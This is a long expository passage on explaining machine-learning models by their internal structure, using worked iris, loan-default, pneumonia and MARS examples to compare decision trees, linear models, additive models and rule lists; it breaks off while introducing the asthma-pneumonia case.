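# Explaining a model by its internal structure: from small decision trees to neural networks

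## What does it mean to explain a model by showing its parts?

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into a prediction. The features might be a borrower's income and age, or the length and width of a petal. A learning algorithm trains the model by fitting the function to past cases with known answers, and the trained model then makes predictions for new cases. Some models contain billions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow how they get from features to prediction. Others are small enough to fit on an index card, and the obvious way to explain one of these is to show it to people. The usual examples are decision trees and linear models.

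A decision tree puts an input through a sequence of tests until it reaches a prediction. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, gives a small example for a much-studied set of 150 irises, fifty from each of three species. The data include the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts beneath the petals). The tree first tests whether the petals are shorter than 2.45 cm. If they are, it predicts *setosa*. Otherwise, it tests whether the petals are narrower than 1.75 cm, and predicts *versicolor* if they are and *virginica* if they are not. It misclassifies six of the 150 flowers.

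The tree has two decision nodes, which are the points where it applies a test and divides. Its three end points, which hold the predictions, are called leaves. A path is the sequence of test results from the top to one leaf, such as "not shorter than 2.45 cm, then narrower than 1.75 cm". The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, so this one has depth two.

A linear model has no tests. It multiplies each feature by a learned number, the weight of that feature, and adds up the results together with a constant:

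f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

In a linear model of house prices, the weight on floor area is the amount each extra square metre adds to the predicted price.

### Model internals and other explanations

In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a section of an online textbook, Molnar sorts explanation methods by what they produce. One category is "model internals", the learned parts of the model, such as the weights of a linear model or the features and thresholds in a decision tree's tests. Other methods produce a number or curve for each feature, a data point (such as a similar case that gets a different prediction), or a simpler model that approximates the original.

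The iris example illustrates the difference. A common feature summary is permutation importance, which measures how much the model's error rises when the values of one feature are shuffled among the flowers. The rise is zero for the sepal measurements, because no test in the tree uses them, and well above zero for petal length. Nobody could work out from these numbers that the threshold is 2.45 cm, or that petal width makes no difference once the petals are short. The tree shows both, but it does not show how much accuracy would suffer without petal length, which permutation importance measures.

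Molnar also distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its structure is simple enough to read, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training. This is a different distinction from whether an explanation shows model internals. Permutation importance is post-hoc even when the model is a readable tree. Pictures of what the detectors inside an image-recognition network respond to are model internals, but producing them takes a further method. The categories also overlap, since each weight of a linear model is both a part of the model and a summary of its feature. A newer version of the chapter, *Methods Overview*, drops the label "model internals" and divides the field into models that are interpretable by design and post-hoc methods, some of which analyse a model's parts while others ignore them. The older label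 is still useful here because it describes what is shown without implying that showing it helps.

A model's internal parts have an advantage over most other explanations because they do the computing. Many post-hoc explanations are separate from the model and can misdescribe it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, put those choices into words. The words could be plausible without describing how the first model chose. The 2.45 cm threshold cannot misdescribe the iris tree in this way, because the tree uses it to send a flower down one branch or the other, though a reader can still misunderstand it.

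### Three kinds of transparency

A person can see a model's parts without being able to use them. Lipton distinguishes three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability is the strictest requirement. A person should be able to take the input and the model's learned numbers and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For the iris tree, this takes seconds. Lipton points out that this can involve two separate requirements, one on the size of the model and one on the work behind each prediction, because the two need not go together. A full binary tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, but each prediction takes twenty tests. A person could work out any prediction in a few minutes without ever getting an overview of the tree.

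Decomposability means that each part of a model, whether a feature, a learned number or a calculation, has a meaning that somebody can state. Lipton's example is a node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Decomposability depends on the features as much as on the model. A test on "component 7" of a compressed customer profile can work well even though nobody can say what it means. Even when the features are easy to understand, their weights can be hard to interpret. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Scope of Interpretability*, also from Molnar's textbook, gives a more familiar example. A model of house prices may give the number of rooms a negative weight, because floor area is already in the model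 and, at a given size, buyers may prefer fewer and bigger rooms. Such a weight has a meaning, but it can't be stated correctly without mentioning the other features.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Algorithmic transparency gives some confidence in what will happen when the model is retrained, but it has little to do with whether a person can understand the resulting model.

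A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a linear model has ten thousand weights, each for the activity of a different gene. Its training is well understood, and a biologist can say what any single weight stands for, but the model is too large for a person to work through by hand or keep in mind. A linear model with three weights is easy to work through by hand, but if each feature is an engineered blend of dozens of measurements, none of the weights has a meaning that a person could state plainly. Lipton concludes that the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks is neither true nor false until someone specifies which property they mean. He adds that a sufficiently deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

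Molnar sets an even stricter standard for understanding a whole model. In *Scope of Interpretability*, he doubts that anyone can imagine a linear model with five features, because people can't picture a surface in more than three dimensions. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, "if at all". In practice people look at parts of a model, such as a single weight or split. Most reading of models therefore relies on decomposability, even when people who praise a model as simple have simulatability in mind.

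### The function, its workings and the world

A reader who has gone through the iris tree and says she understands it might mean at least three things. *ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022), a philosophical study of why linear models and trees count as interpretable, distinguishes these meanings.

Someone who is shown the parts of a model of irises may understand the model, or may use it to understand something about irises. Räz sets the second kind of understanding aside because it depends on whether the model represents the world correctly, and a person can understand a bad model very well. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds are connected. According to Räz, Sullivan has argued that people already understand machine learning models well enough to learn about the world from them; Räz and Beisbart dispute this. *Methods Overview* points out that anyone who interprets a model in place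 of the data has to assume that the model's structure reflects the world, and that this assumption needs its own argument.

Understanding a model can mean knowing the function it computes, that is, which inputs lead to which outputs, or knowing the inner workings that produce those outputs. A second iris tree shows the difference. It first compares petal width with 1.75 cm and then, whatever the result, compares petal length with 2.45 cm. On both branches it labels flowers with short petals *setosa*, and it labels the rest *versicolor* if their petals are narrow and *virginica* if they are wide. This tree has three decision nodes and four leaves, while Loh's has two and three, and it tests a different feature first, but the two trees give the same prediction for every possible flower. "Petal length comes first" is therefore a fact about the workings of Loh's tree alone, while "all flowers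 with petals shorter than 2.45 cm get the label *setosa*" is a fact about the function and holds for both trees.

Räz wants to understand the function a model computes, and considers the model's workings only so far as they help with that. He observes that one popular argument for trees, that they reach a prediction through a series of simple yes-or-no decisions, is strictly speaking about how the model processes an input. This matters for any attempt to explain a model by its structure, because a diagram of a tree shows its workings, while most people want to know how the model will behave. They have to infer the behavior from the workings, and in a tree with two tests this inference is so short that it is easy to miss.

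Räz wants grasping a model to be something that people can teach, acquire and check in one another, so a reader's feeling of understanding is not enough. He takes two tests from the philosophy of science. De Regt and Dieks proposed that a person grasps a theory or model if she can anticipate its consequences qualitatively, without calculating. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test is whether she can reason with it and manipulate it, and in particular say what would be different if something else were different.

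Both tests are easy to try on the tree. For the first, the reader should be able to say, without any arithmetic, that long, wide petals lead to *virginica* and that the sepals never matter. For the second, she gets a flower from the data with sepals of 5.6 by 3.0 cm and petals of 4.5 by 1.5 cm, which the tree labels *versicolor*. She should predict that widening the petals to 1.8 cm would change the label to *virginica*, that shortening them to 2 cm instead would make it *setosa* at any width, and that doubling the sepals would change nothing. If she gets these right, she has grasped the function, at least around this flower, even if she doesn't remember the order of the tree's tests.

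Linear models pass the same tests for a different reason. In a linear model of house prices, an extra square metre adds the same amount to the predicted price of a cottage as to that of a mansion, so a person who knows how the prediction responds to each feature at one point knows how it responds everywhere. With a tree, the reader cannot infer how short-petalled irises are classified from how long-petalled ones are, and has to learn first how the tree divides up all possible inputs and then what it predicts for each region. Räz concludes that linear models and trees are interpretable in two different ways, with no common mathematical property behind them. He also treats understanding as a matter of degree, so he does not have to set an exact limit on the size of a small tree.

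### Where the belief in readable trees came from

Morgan and Sonquist published the first regression tree algorithm in 1963, but according to Loh it attracted little interest among statisticians. Interest revived with the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. Their software, CART, took its name from the book's initials.

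The book's best-known example shows the appeal. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* recounts it: doctors in San Diego had recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients, and the algorithm reduced them to three questions for finding patients at risk of dying within 30 days. The questions concerned the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the patient had sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. This short test was more accurate than any other then known. Its shortness came from pruning. CART grows a very large tree and cuts it back to minimise

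R(T) + α × (number of leaves),

where R(T) is the cost of the tree's mistakes and α is a penalty for each leaf, and it then uses cases held out from training to choose among the pruned trees. Nothing in the procedure measures whether a person can read the result. The aim is to predict well on new patients, and a readable tree is a welcome by-product when it happens.

Statisticians were slow to take up CART. In an interview that Fisher (2015) published as *A Conversation with Jerry Friedman*, Friedman recalled that they responded to it with "What's this for? What do you do with it?" Friedman credited Ross Quinlan and other machine learning researchers with making trees popular. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan's purpose was to use examples to build expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge. Specialists therefore had to be able to recognise a tree as knowledge,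 but later in 1986 Quinlan warned in *Simplifying Decision Trees* that accurate trees are often too complex for experts to understand. In *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, Gaines quotes Quinlan on an extreme case from Donald Michie, a tree for a chess endgame that was derived from the complete set of positions and was correct in every one. Chess experts could not understand it at all, and Michie called it "a total blackout".

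The doubts did little harm to the reputation. By the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, were turning neural networks into trees in order to make them comprehensible. And in 2001 Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote the line that people still repeat: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." (For prediction he gave them a B.)

His evidence was an anecdote from a study of delays in Colorado criminal trials in the late 1970s. He grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing and explained it to an assembly of the state's judges. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

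The story is rather thin evidence for the A+. The tree was large and the judge had removed a single node, so the story supports decomposability but has no bearing on simulatability. The judge also made a claim about the world when he said that people in District N were dragging their feet. The split showed only that, among the cases that reached it, those from District N took longer. An unusual mix of cases or a shortage of courtrooms could have produced the same split. Earlier in the same article, Breiman had complained about statisticians who fit a regression and then announce discoveries, and his objection also holds for trees: "The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

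## What can be learned from reading a small decision tree?

A loan decision is a better example here than classifying a flower, because a refused applicant may want to contest the decision and the lender is accountable for it. In this invented example, a lender trains a tree of depth two on records of 1,000 past loans, 200 of which ended in default.

The first test is whether the applicant missed a payment in the last year. Of the 300 past borrowers who had missed a payment, 120 defaulted, compared with 80 of the other 700. For applicants who missed a payment, the next test is whether their debt exceeds 40% of their income. For the others, it is whether they have been in their job for less than a year. The decision at a leaf is to refuse the applicant if most of the past loans there ended in default, and otherwise to approve.

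| Path | Past loans | Defaults | Estimated risk | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt above 40% | 150 | 90 | 60% | Refuse | 60 |
| Missed payment, debt 40% or less | 150 | 30 | 20% | Approve | 30 |
| No missed payment, under a year in job | 100 | 30 | 30% | Approve | 30 |
| No missed payment, a year or more in job | 600 | 50 | 8.3% | Approve | 50 |

The estimated risk is the share of the leaf's past loans that ended in default. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, defines a leaf's probabilities the same way. An error is a past case in which the tree would have refused a borrower who repaid or approved one who defaulted.

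### How training picks the tests

The training algorithm finds the tests by trial. Starting with all 1,000 loans, it tries every feature with every threshold, scores each candidate and keeps the best. Two thresholds that divide the loans in the same way count as one, which limits the number of candidates. According to the AMS article on the heart-attack tree, that number is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the number of features. With ten features, that would be about 10,000 candidates for the first test, which a computer can score very quickly.

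The usual score is based on Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are. If pₖ is the share of the group with outcome k, then

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

This is the chance that two loans drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) had different outcomes. It is 0 if all the loans ended the same way and, with two outcomes, at most 0.5. For the full set of loans, 80% repaid and 20% in default, it is

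1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.320

The missed-payment test creates one group with a default rate of 40% and another with a rate of 11.4%. Their impurities are 0.4800 and 0.2024. The first group is more mixed than the full set was, but it is also the smaller of the two, and the algorithm weights each group by its share of the loans:

0.3 × 0.4800 + 0.7 × 0.2024 = 0.286

The test therefore lowers the impurity by 0.034, and the algorithm puts it first because no other candidate test lowered the impurity by more. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. The debt test lowers the first group's impurity from 0.480 to 0.400, and the employment test lowers the second group's from 0.202 to 0.191. The search stops here because the lender has set a maximum depth of two. The lender could also have set a minimum number of loans per leaf or a minimum fall in impurity.

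Scoring tests by how many errors they remove would give the first test a score of zero. A tree with no tests would approve everyone and make 200 errors. After the missed-payment test, most borrowers in both groups are still people who repaid, so the tree would still approve everyone and make the same 200 errors. Yet this test makes the debt test possible, and the debt test removes 30 errors. *Tree-Based Methods* (James, 2023), a chapter of a standard statistics textbook, says that the error rate is not sensitive enough for growing trees. It also advises against stopping at the first test that seems to achieve little, since a very good one may follow it.

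The search is greedy, which means it takes the best test at each step without looking ahead. The result may not be the best tree of its size. Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, greedy training isn't guaranteed to find it.

The finished tree can also take the form of a formula. Its tests divide all possible applicants into regions, one for each leaf, and the prediction is constant within each region. If 1(…) stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and for 0 when it doesn't, the estimated risk is

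f(x) = 0.60 × 1(missed payment, debt above 40%)
+ 0.20 × 1(missed payment, debt 40% or less)
+ 0.30 × 1(no missed payment, under a year in job)
+ 0.083 × 1(no missed payment, a year or more in job)

Every applicant meets exactly one of the four conditions, so the other three terms are zero. The formula gives the function the tree computes but leaves out the order of the tests, which is part of how the tree computes it.

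### What the reader gets

The simplest use of the tree is to trace one decision. Suppose an applicant missed a payment last spring, owes 46% of her income and has been in her job for five years. Two tests lead her to the first leaf, which is a refusal. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, treat each path as a rule whose conditions are joined by "and". Exactly one rule applies to any case, and there are as many rules as leaves. We can follow this applicant's decision by checking two conditions, but to know the whole model we have to read all four rules.

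Molnar's *Decision trees* shows how to split a prediction into contributions from each test. The applicant's estimate starts at the overall default rate of 20%, rises to 40% because of her missed payment and then to 60% because of her debt, so each test adds 20 percentage points. For someone with a missed payment and little debt, the estimate goes from 20% to 40% and back to 20%. These contributions depend on the order of the tests, so a tree that tested debt first could split the same 60% differently. They also don't show whether a decision needed every test on its path.

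Three of the four leaves approve, so the whole tree can be summarized in one rule, which is to refuse only applicants who have missed a payment and have debt above 40% of income. This rule holds for every possible applicant, including kinds that never occurred among the 1,000 past borrowers. For example, someone with no missed payments and debts of three times their income would get the loan. The lender may not have intended that, and could discover it from the tree before any such person applied. Comparing the leaves also shows that people with a clean record and a new job have a higher estimated risk (30%) than people with a missed payment and little debt (20%), so the first test alone doesn't separate good risks from bad ones.

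The same rule shows what would reverse a refusal. The woman with debt at 46% of her income would get the loan if she reduced the debt to 40% or less. She would also get it once her missed payment was more than a year old, since both leaves on that side are approvals. Staying longer in her job would make no difference. Molnar considers it a strength of trees that a prediction can be compared with the other leaves, which serve as ready-made "what if" cases. The tree doesn't show which change would be easiest for her, since that depends on her circumstances, and a change that reverses the decision may not make her more likely to repay.

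A reader can also learn which features the tree doesn't use. Suppose the lender's records also include age, postcode and the purpose of the loan. No test uses them, so two applicants who differ only in these features always get the same prediction, although an unused feature can still affect predictions through a correlated one that the tree does use. Räz observes that people may be able to understand a small tree even when the data include a great many features, because they can ignore every feature the tree doesn't test.

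Specialists can dispute the exact thresholds in a tree. In the loan tree, an applicant with a missed payment has an estimated risk of 20% if her debt is 39.9% of income, and 60% if it is 40.1%. No loan officer would believe that the risk triples at that point, or that it is the same at 41% as at 95%. Molnar describes a similar jump in a tree for house prices that splits at 100.5 square metres. An online calculator based on this tree gives the same price for 99 and 100 square metres but adds €5,000 at 101, which confuses owners who aren't sure whether to count a small storage room.

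Specialists can also compare a threshold with what they already know. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* describes a tree whose first test is the level of LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. This test alone separated 87% of the samples, with more than 96% accuracy. Earlier research had linked levels above 445 units per litre with death in severe cases, so doctors could compare the tree's threshold with that figure. This only works if the threshold is in units that people use. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a tree for diagnosing Covid-19 tests whether lung capacity is at most −1.02, because the data are in standard deviations from the mean. A lung specialist can't judge that threshold until it is converted to litres.

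### Counts, risks and errors

Many tree diagrams also print the number of training cases in each leaf, which helps the reader judge how much to trust each estimate. In the loan tree, the 8.3% comes from 600 loans and the 30% from only 100. Chance alone could easily move the 30% by five percentage points, but the 8.3% by only about one.

A tree in *Rule-based Models*, lecture slides from the Munich statistics group SLDS LMU, shows how much these counts can matter. The tree predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. For days colder than 12 °C, it predicts 4,860 rentals between day 435 and day 720 of the records, and 1,698 from day 721 onwards. The records cover the 731 days of 2011 and 2012, and the lower figure comes from 1% of them, about a week at the end of December 2012. A reader will suspect that Christmas explains the low figure, and can also see that the tree would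 predict 1,698 rentals for every cold day in later years.

The employment test in the loan tree changes the estimated risk but not the decision, so its importance depends on which one a reader is asking about. Among applicants with no missed payment, a new job raises the estimated risk from 8.3% to 30%, but the tree approves them either way. The test has no effect if the lender uses only the decision, but people in new jobs will pay more if the lender also uses the risk to set interest rates.

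Real trees also contain tests like this one. James shows a tree for predicting heart disease, trained on 303 patients with chest pain. One of its tests, on the resting electrocardiogram, leads to two leaves that both predict disease. All nine training patients in one leaf had the disease, compared with seven of the eleven in the other. The test removes no errors, but it lowers the impurity by separating a near-certain prediction from a doubtful one.

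Feature importance, a common summary of a tree, can be misleading here. Molnar measures a feature's importance by adding up the falls in impurity from all the tests that use it, then scaling the totals to sum to 100. For the loan tree, with each fall weighted by the number of loans that reach the test, this gives about 52 for missed payments, 36 for debt and 12 for employment. An applicant who hears that employment has an importance of 12 will reasonably assume that it can affect whether she gets the loan, but the leaves show that it can't. The pruning procedure in the AMS article would remove the employment test because it prevents no errors. Removing it would leave every decision the same but give all 700 people with no missed payment the same estimated risk of 11.4%.

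The leaves also show where the tree goes wrong. It makes 170 errors on the past loans, only 30 fewer than if it had approved everyone. Sixty of these errors are borrowers who repaid but whom the tree would have refused, and they make up four in ten of the borrowers in the refusal leaf. The other 110 are defaults that the tree would have approved. Fifty of these are in the largest leaf, where they are hard to find because only one borrower in twelve defaulted. A developer can therefore see in which leaves a new feature would have to separate borrowers who repay from those who default.

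The total of 170 treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they may not be. According to the AMS article, Breiman and his colleagues treated missing a heart patient in danger as 8/3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the lender used the same ratio for defaults and mistaken refusals, it would refuse wherever the risk exceeded 3/11, or about 27%. The tests and counts would stay the same, but the leaf for people with a clean record and a new job would change from approve to refuse. The employment test, which had made no difference to the decision, would then decide the outcome for everyone with no missed payment.

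### Why these readings are exact

The rule "refuse only if the applicant missed a payment and has debt above 40% of income" follows from the four leaves, so it describes the model's behavior exactly, and anyone can check it by going through them. As with the iris tree, the model computes its output using the tests shown in the diagram, so it needs no separate explanation method. SLDS LMU's *Inherently Interpretable Models*, from the same course in Munich, notes that doing without one "eliminates a source of error".

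The diagram does have to match the software exactly. If it shows 40% where the software uses 40.4%, it will put an applicant at 40.2% on the wrong branch. The reader also has to know what the features mean, such as whether a payment that arrived two days late counts as missed. Even then, only statements about the model are exact. The tree certainly refuses people with a missed payment and high debt, but the 60% is an estimate, based on 150 past borrowers, of what similar people will do.

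### What the tree leaves out

A finished tree contains the results of training but not the reasons for them. The iris tree's threshold of 2.45 cm is the midpoint between the longest *setosa* petal in the data, at 1.9 cm, and the shortest petal of the other two species, at 3.0 cm. Any threshold in between would divide the 150 flowers equally well, but someone who sees only the tree could mistake 2.45 cm for a botanical measurement. Similarly, James has a tree for baseball players' salaries that tests whether a player has spent less than 4.5 years in the major leagues. The data contain only whole years, and 4.5 is halfway between four and five.

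Even the midpoint depends on the scale used to record the data, as Gramfort (2019) pointed out in *Decision tree results sometimes different with scaled data* on the scikit-learn mailing list. If the nearest incomes on either side of a split are 20,000 and 80,000, the threshold is 50,000. If the data hold the logarithms of those incomes, the threshold corresponds to an income of 40,000. An applicant who earns 45,000 would go down different branches of the two trees, although both were trained on the same borrowers.

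The tree also doesn't show which other tests were almost chosen. scikit-learn's guide prints an iris tree whose first test is whether the petals are at most 0.80 cm wide, and the tree never uses petal length. Testing whether the petals are at most 2.45 cm long isolates the fifty *setosa* flowers just as well, so the two tests have the same score. The algorithm breaks such ties at random, according to the documentation in NeuroData's *Source code for sktree.tree._classes*. Someone who sees only one of the possible trees can't tell that the other feature would have worked equally well.

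Training software can report the next-best tests as well as the one it chose, and their scores are sometimes close. In a printout from the R Project for 146 patients with prostate cancer, the chosen first test uses the grade of the tumour and scores 24.88. A test on the Gleason score, another way of grading the same tumours, scores 21.63. In a University of Auckland printout for a tree that predicts a spinal deformity, the chosen first test scores 6.76 and the next best 2.87. Drawings of the two trees would give both first tests the same prominence, despite this difference.

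A tree-building algorithm can also choose a feature because it offers more possible splits. A yes-or-no feature such as a missed payment offers only one, while debt as a share of income may offer hundreds, and one of these may score well by luck. SLDS LMU's slides illustrate this bias with a simulation of 200 cases and three features unrelated to the outcome, which have two, four and eight possible values. Over 500 repetitions, an unbiased method would choose each feature for the first test about equally often, but the standard algorithm favours features with many values. Appearing in the loan tree is therefore weaker evidence of importance for debt than for missed payments.

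The counts in the leaves come from the loans used to train the tree, so the 170 errors don't show how well it would do with new applicants. Measuring that requires data that wasn't used in training. *Machine learning, whole genome sequencing, and Mendelian randomization*, a study of 143 Covid-19 patients, used small trees to separate severe cases from mild ones. The researchers split the patients at random 1,000 times, each time training a tree on 70% of them and testing it on the rest. On average, the trees were right about 88% of the time. Calling every case severe would have been right 69% of the time, since 99 of the patients had severe cases.

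A tree that does well on held-out patients from the same source as its training data may still fail elsewhere. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan et al., 2020) used the records of 485 people from the Wuhan region to find three blood measurements that predicted death with more than 90% accuracy. The model was a simple tree that any doctor could follow. *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value* (Ferreira, 2022) reports that the tree performed poorly on data from outside the study, possibly because it had fitted the original patients too closely.

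## What do the weights, curves and rules of other simple models reveal?

The lender in the loan example could have trained a linear model, an additive model or a rule list on the same 1,000 records. These models can also be small enough to read, but their parts mean different things, and someone who reads a weight or a rule as if it were a leaf of a tree will misinterpret it.

### Weights

When the outcome is yes or no, as with default, the usual linear model is logistic regression. Its weighted sum is only a score, s, which a fixed formula turns into a probability:

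p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of −1 to 27% and a score of −3 to about 5%. Suppose the lender's model (again invented) is

s = −3 + 1.5 × (missed payment) + 0.03 × (debt as % of income) − 0.1 × (years in job)

where "missed payment" is 1 or 0. The applicant who missed a payment, owes 46% of her income and has been in her job for five years gets a score of −3 + 1.5 + 1.38 − 0.5 = −0.62, which is a risk of 35%. If she reduced her debt to 40%, her score would fall by 0.18 and her risk to 31%.

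The weights also show how much of one input equals or offsets a given amount of another. A missed payment adds as much to the score as 50 percentage points of debt, and 15 more years in a job offset it. The loan tree has no such fixed rates. But in the tree, debt matters only for people who have missed a payment. This linear model can't represent that, because it adds 0.03 per percentage point of debt for everyone.

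The size of a weight depends on the units of its input, so a weight of 0.03 beside one of 1.5 doesn't mean that debt hardly matters. If the lender recorded debt as a fraction of income, its weight would be 3 and every prediction would stay the same. Each weight has a constant effect on the score, but not on the probability. Adding 1 to the score always multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, but this raises one applicant's probability from 50% to 73% and another's from 1.8% to 4.7%.

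### Curves

A linear model has to treat each extra year of age alike, whether the person is 30 or 80. Generalised additive models, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented in the 1980s, remove this restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

s = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The curves can have almost any shape, but each feature's contribution still doesn't depend on the other features, so a reader can look at the curves one at a time. The classic training method fits each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. A newer version, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves from thousands of tiny trees. Each tree uses a single feature, so the trees for that feature add up to one curve.

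Raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves every prediction the same, so the height of a curve has no meaning by itself. The software therefore shifts each curve to average zero over the training data. A positive value then means that the feature raises the person's score relative to the average.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), presents a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that includes a curve for age. The curve is flat at −0.27 up to the age of 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. The baseline risk is about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.197. If all the other terms are zero, a patient of 40 has a score of −2.467 and a risk of 7.8%, while a patient of 86 has a score of −1.847 and a risk of 13.6%.

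The curve also has details that nobody had thought to look for. It jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86, and drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect the first jump has to do with retirement and changes in health insurance. They think the drop is probably not real, because the data include very few people that old.

Their model adds terms for some pairs of features to a plain additive model, and readers see these terms as heat maps. In the map for age and cancer, the added risk for patients with cancer is highest among the youngest and declines with age, while for patients without cancer it rises with age. To see how age affects a cancer patient's predicted risk, a reader has to add the map to the age curve.

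### Rules in order

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. The loan tree can take this form:

1. If the applicant missed a payment and has debt above 40% of income, the risk is 60%.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, the risk is 20%.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the job for less than a year, the risk is 30%.
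4. Otherwise, the risk is 8.3%.

Someone with a new job, a missed payment and debt of 30% doesn't fit the first rule but does fit the second, so the list gives 20% and stops there. The third rule appears to be about everyone in a new job but covers only those who haven't missed a payment. If the lender moved it to the top, the figure for an applicant with a new job, a missed payment and heavy debt would fall from 60% to 30%. The meaning of a rule depends on all the rules above it, whereas a weight in a linear model means the same wherever it stands in the formula. The later rules in a long list can therefore be hard to interpret even when each one is short.

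### Two ways to grasp a function

The lender's two models show what Räz means when he writes that people understand linear models and trees in different ways. Because each feature has the same effect on the score everywhere, four predictions are enough to work out the whole linear formula. One is for any applicant, and the other three each change one of her features. (The reader has to convert the probabilities back into scores first.)

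Generalising from one applicant doesn't work with the loan tree. For an applicant with no missed payments, ten years in her job and debt of 30%, the tree's estimate stays at 8.3% even if her debt rises to 300%. Someone who generalised from her case would conclude that debt doesn't affect the estimate, but for people who have missed a payment, debt above 40% triples it. In Räz's terms, people understand a linear model bottom-up, through the form of the function, and a tree top-down, through its partition, the way its tests divide up all possible applicants.

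Linear models and small decision trees have almost nothing in common mathematically. Linear functions are continuous and never change direction, while small trees jump from one value to another and can go up and then down. Only constant functions, which give everybody the same prediction, belong to both families. Someone also has to limit a tree's size, because a tree that grows freely can match arbitrarily complicated functions, whereas a linear model keeps its simple form whatever the data.

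By the same reasoning, rule lists belong with trees. Additive models are closer to linear ones, although a reader can't work out the rest of a curve from a single point. She has to read the whole age curve, for example, but the same curve applies to every patient.

### MARS and the case against a single property

If interpretability were one property, a model that combined the two types might show what it is. Räz tests this with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which Jerome Friedman, a co-developer of CART, published in 1991. MARS is built from functions written (x − t)₊, which are 0 up to a point t, called a knot, and then rise in a straight line as x − t. Each has a mirror image, (t − x)₊, which is t − x below the knot and 0 above it. Starting from a constant, the algorithm repeatedly adds the pair that reduces the error most, either alone or multiplied by a term already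 in the model. It then prunes the terms that contribute least.

Here is a small invented model of this kind, which predicts the lender's loss on a loan in dollars:

loss = 100 + 4 × (debt − 40)₊ + 1 × (debt − 40)₊ × (5 − years in job)₊

With debt of 40% or less, the model predicts a loss of $100 regardless of the other inputs. Above 40%, each percentage point of debt adds $4 for someone with at least five years in the job and $7 for someone with two years, so at 50% debt the predicted losses are $140 and $170. To read the model, we first find the applicant's region, as in a tree. Within that region, with years in the job held fixed, debt has a constant slope, as in a linear model.

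The amount of pruning in MARS depends on a balance between fit and a penalty for complexity. Räz points out that the penalty has two parts, one for using many variables, which he associates with linear models, and one for using many splits, which he associates with trees. He finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between them. In his view, the two kinds of simplicity remain separate in MARS, and the user has to trade one off against the other.

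I'd give the penalty little importance because it mainly stops the model from fitting noise and would be needed even if nobody read the result.

 The worked example is better evidence, since reading it takes two different steps, and being good at one doesn't help with the other.

Räz also argues more generally that the things that make a model harder to grasp don't combine into a single scale. He lists four: more inputs, a larger model, more irregular curves and more complicated interactions between features. A small tree can make the effect of one feature depend on several others, so judged by interactions alone it would count as harder to grasp than any additive model, yet people can read it. Räz calls this variety benign and compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check each proof.

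This is a good argument against scoring interpretability from a model's form, but understanding could still be the same ability in every case. A reader of the loan tree and a reader of the linear model can both be asked how a prediction would change if the applicant were different, though Räz has shown that they prepare to answer in different ways.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a problem began in the mid-1990s, with a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. It has 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, laboratory tests and chest X-ray findings.

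Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, the network predicted a higher risk for the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The project also trained a less accurate system that produced rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

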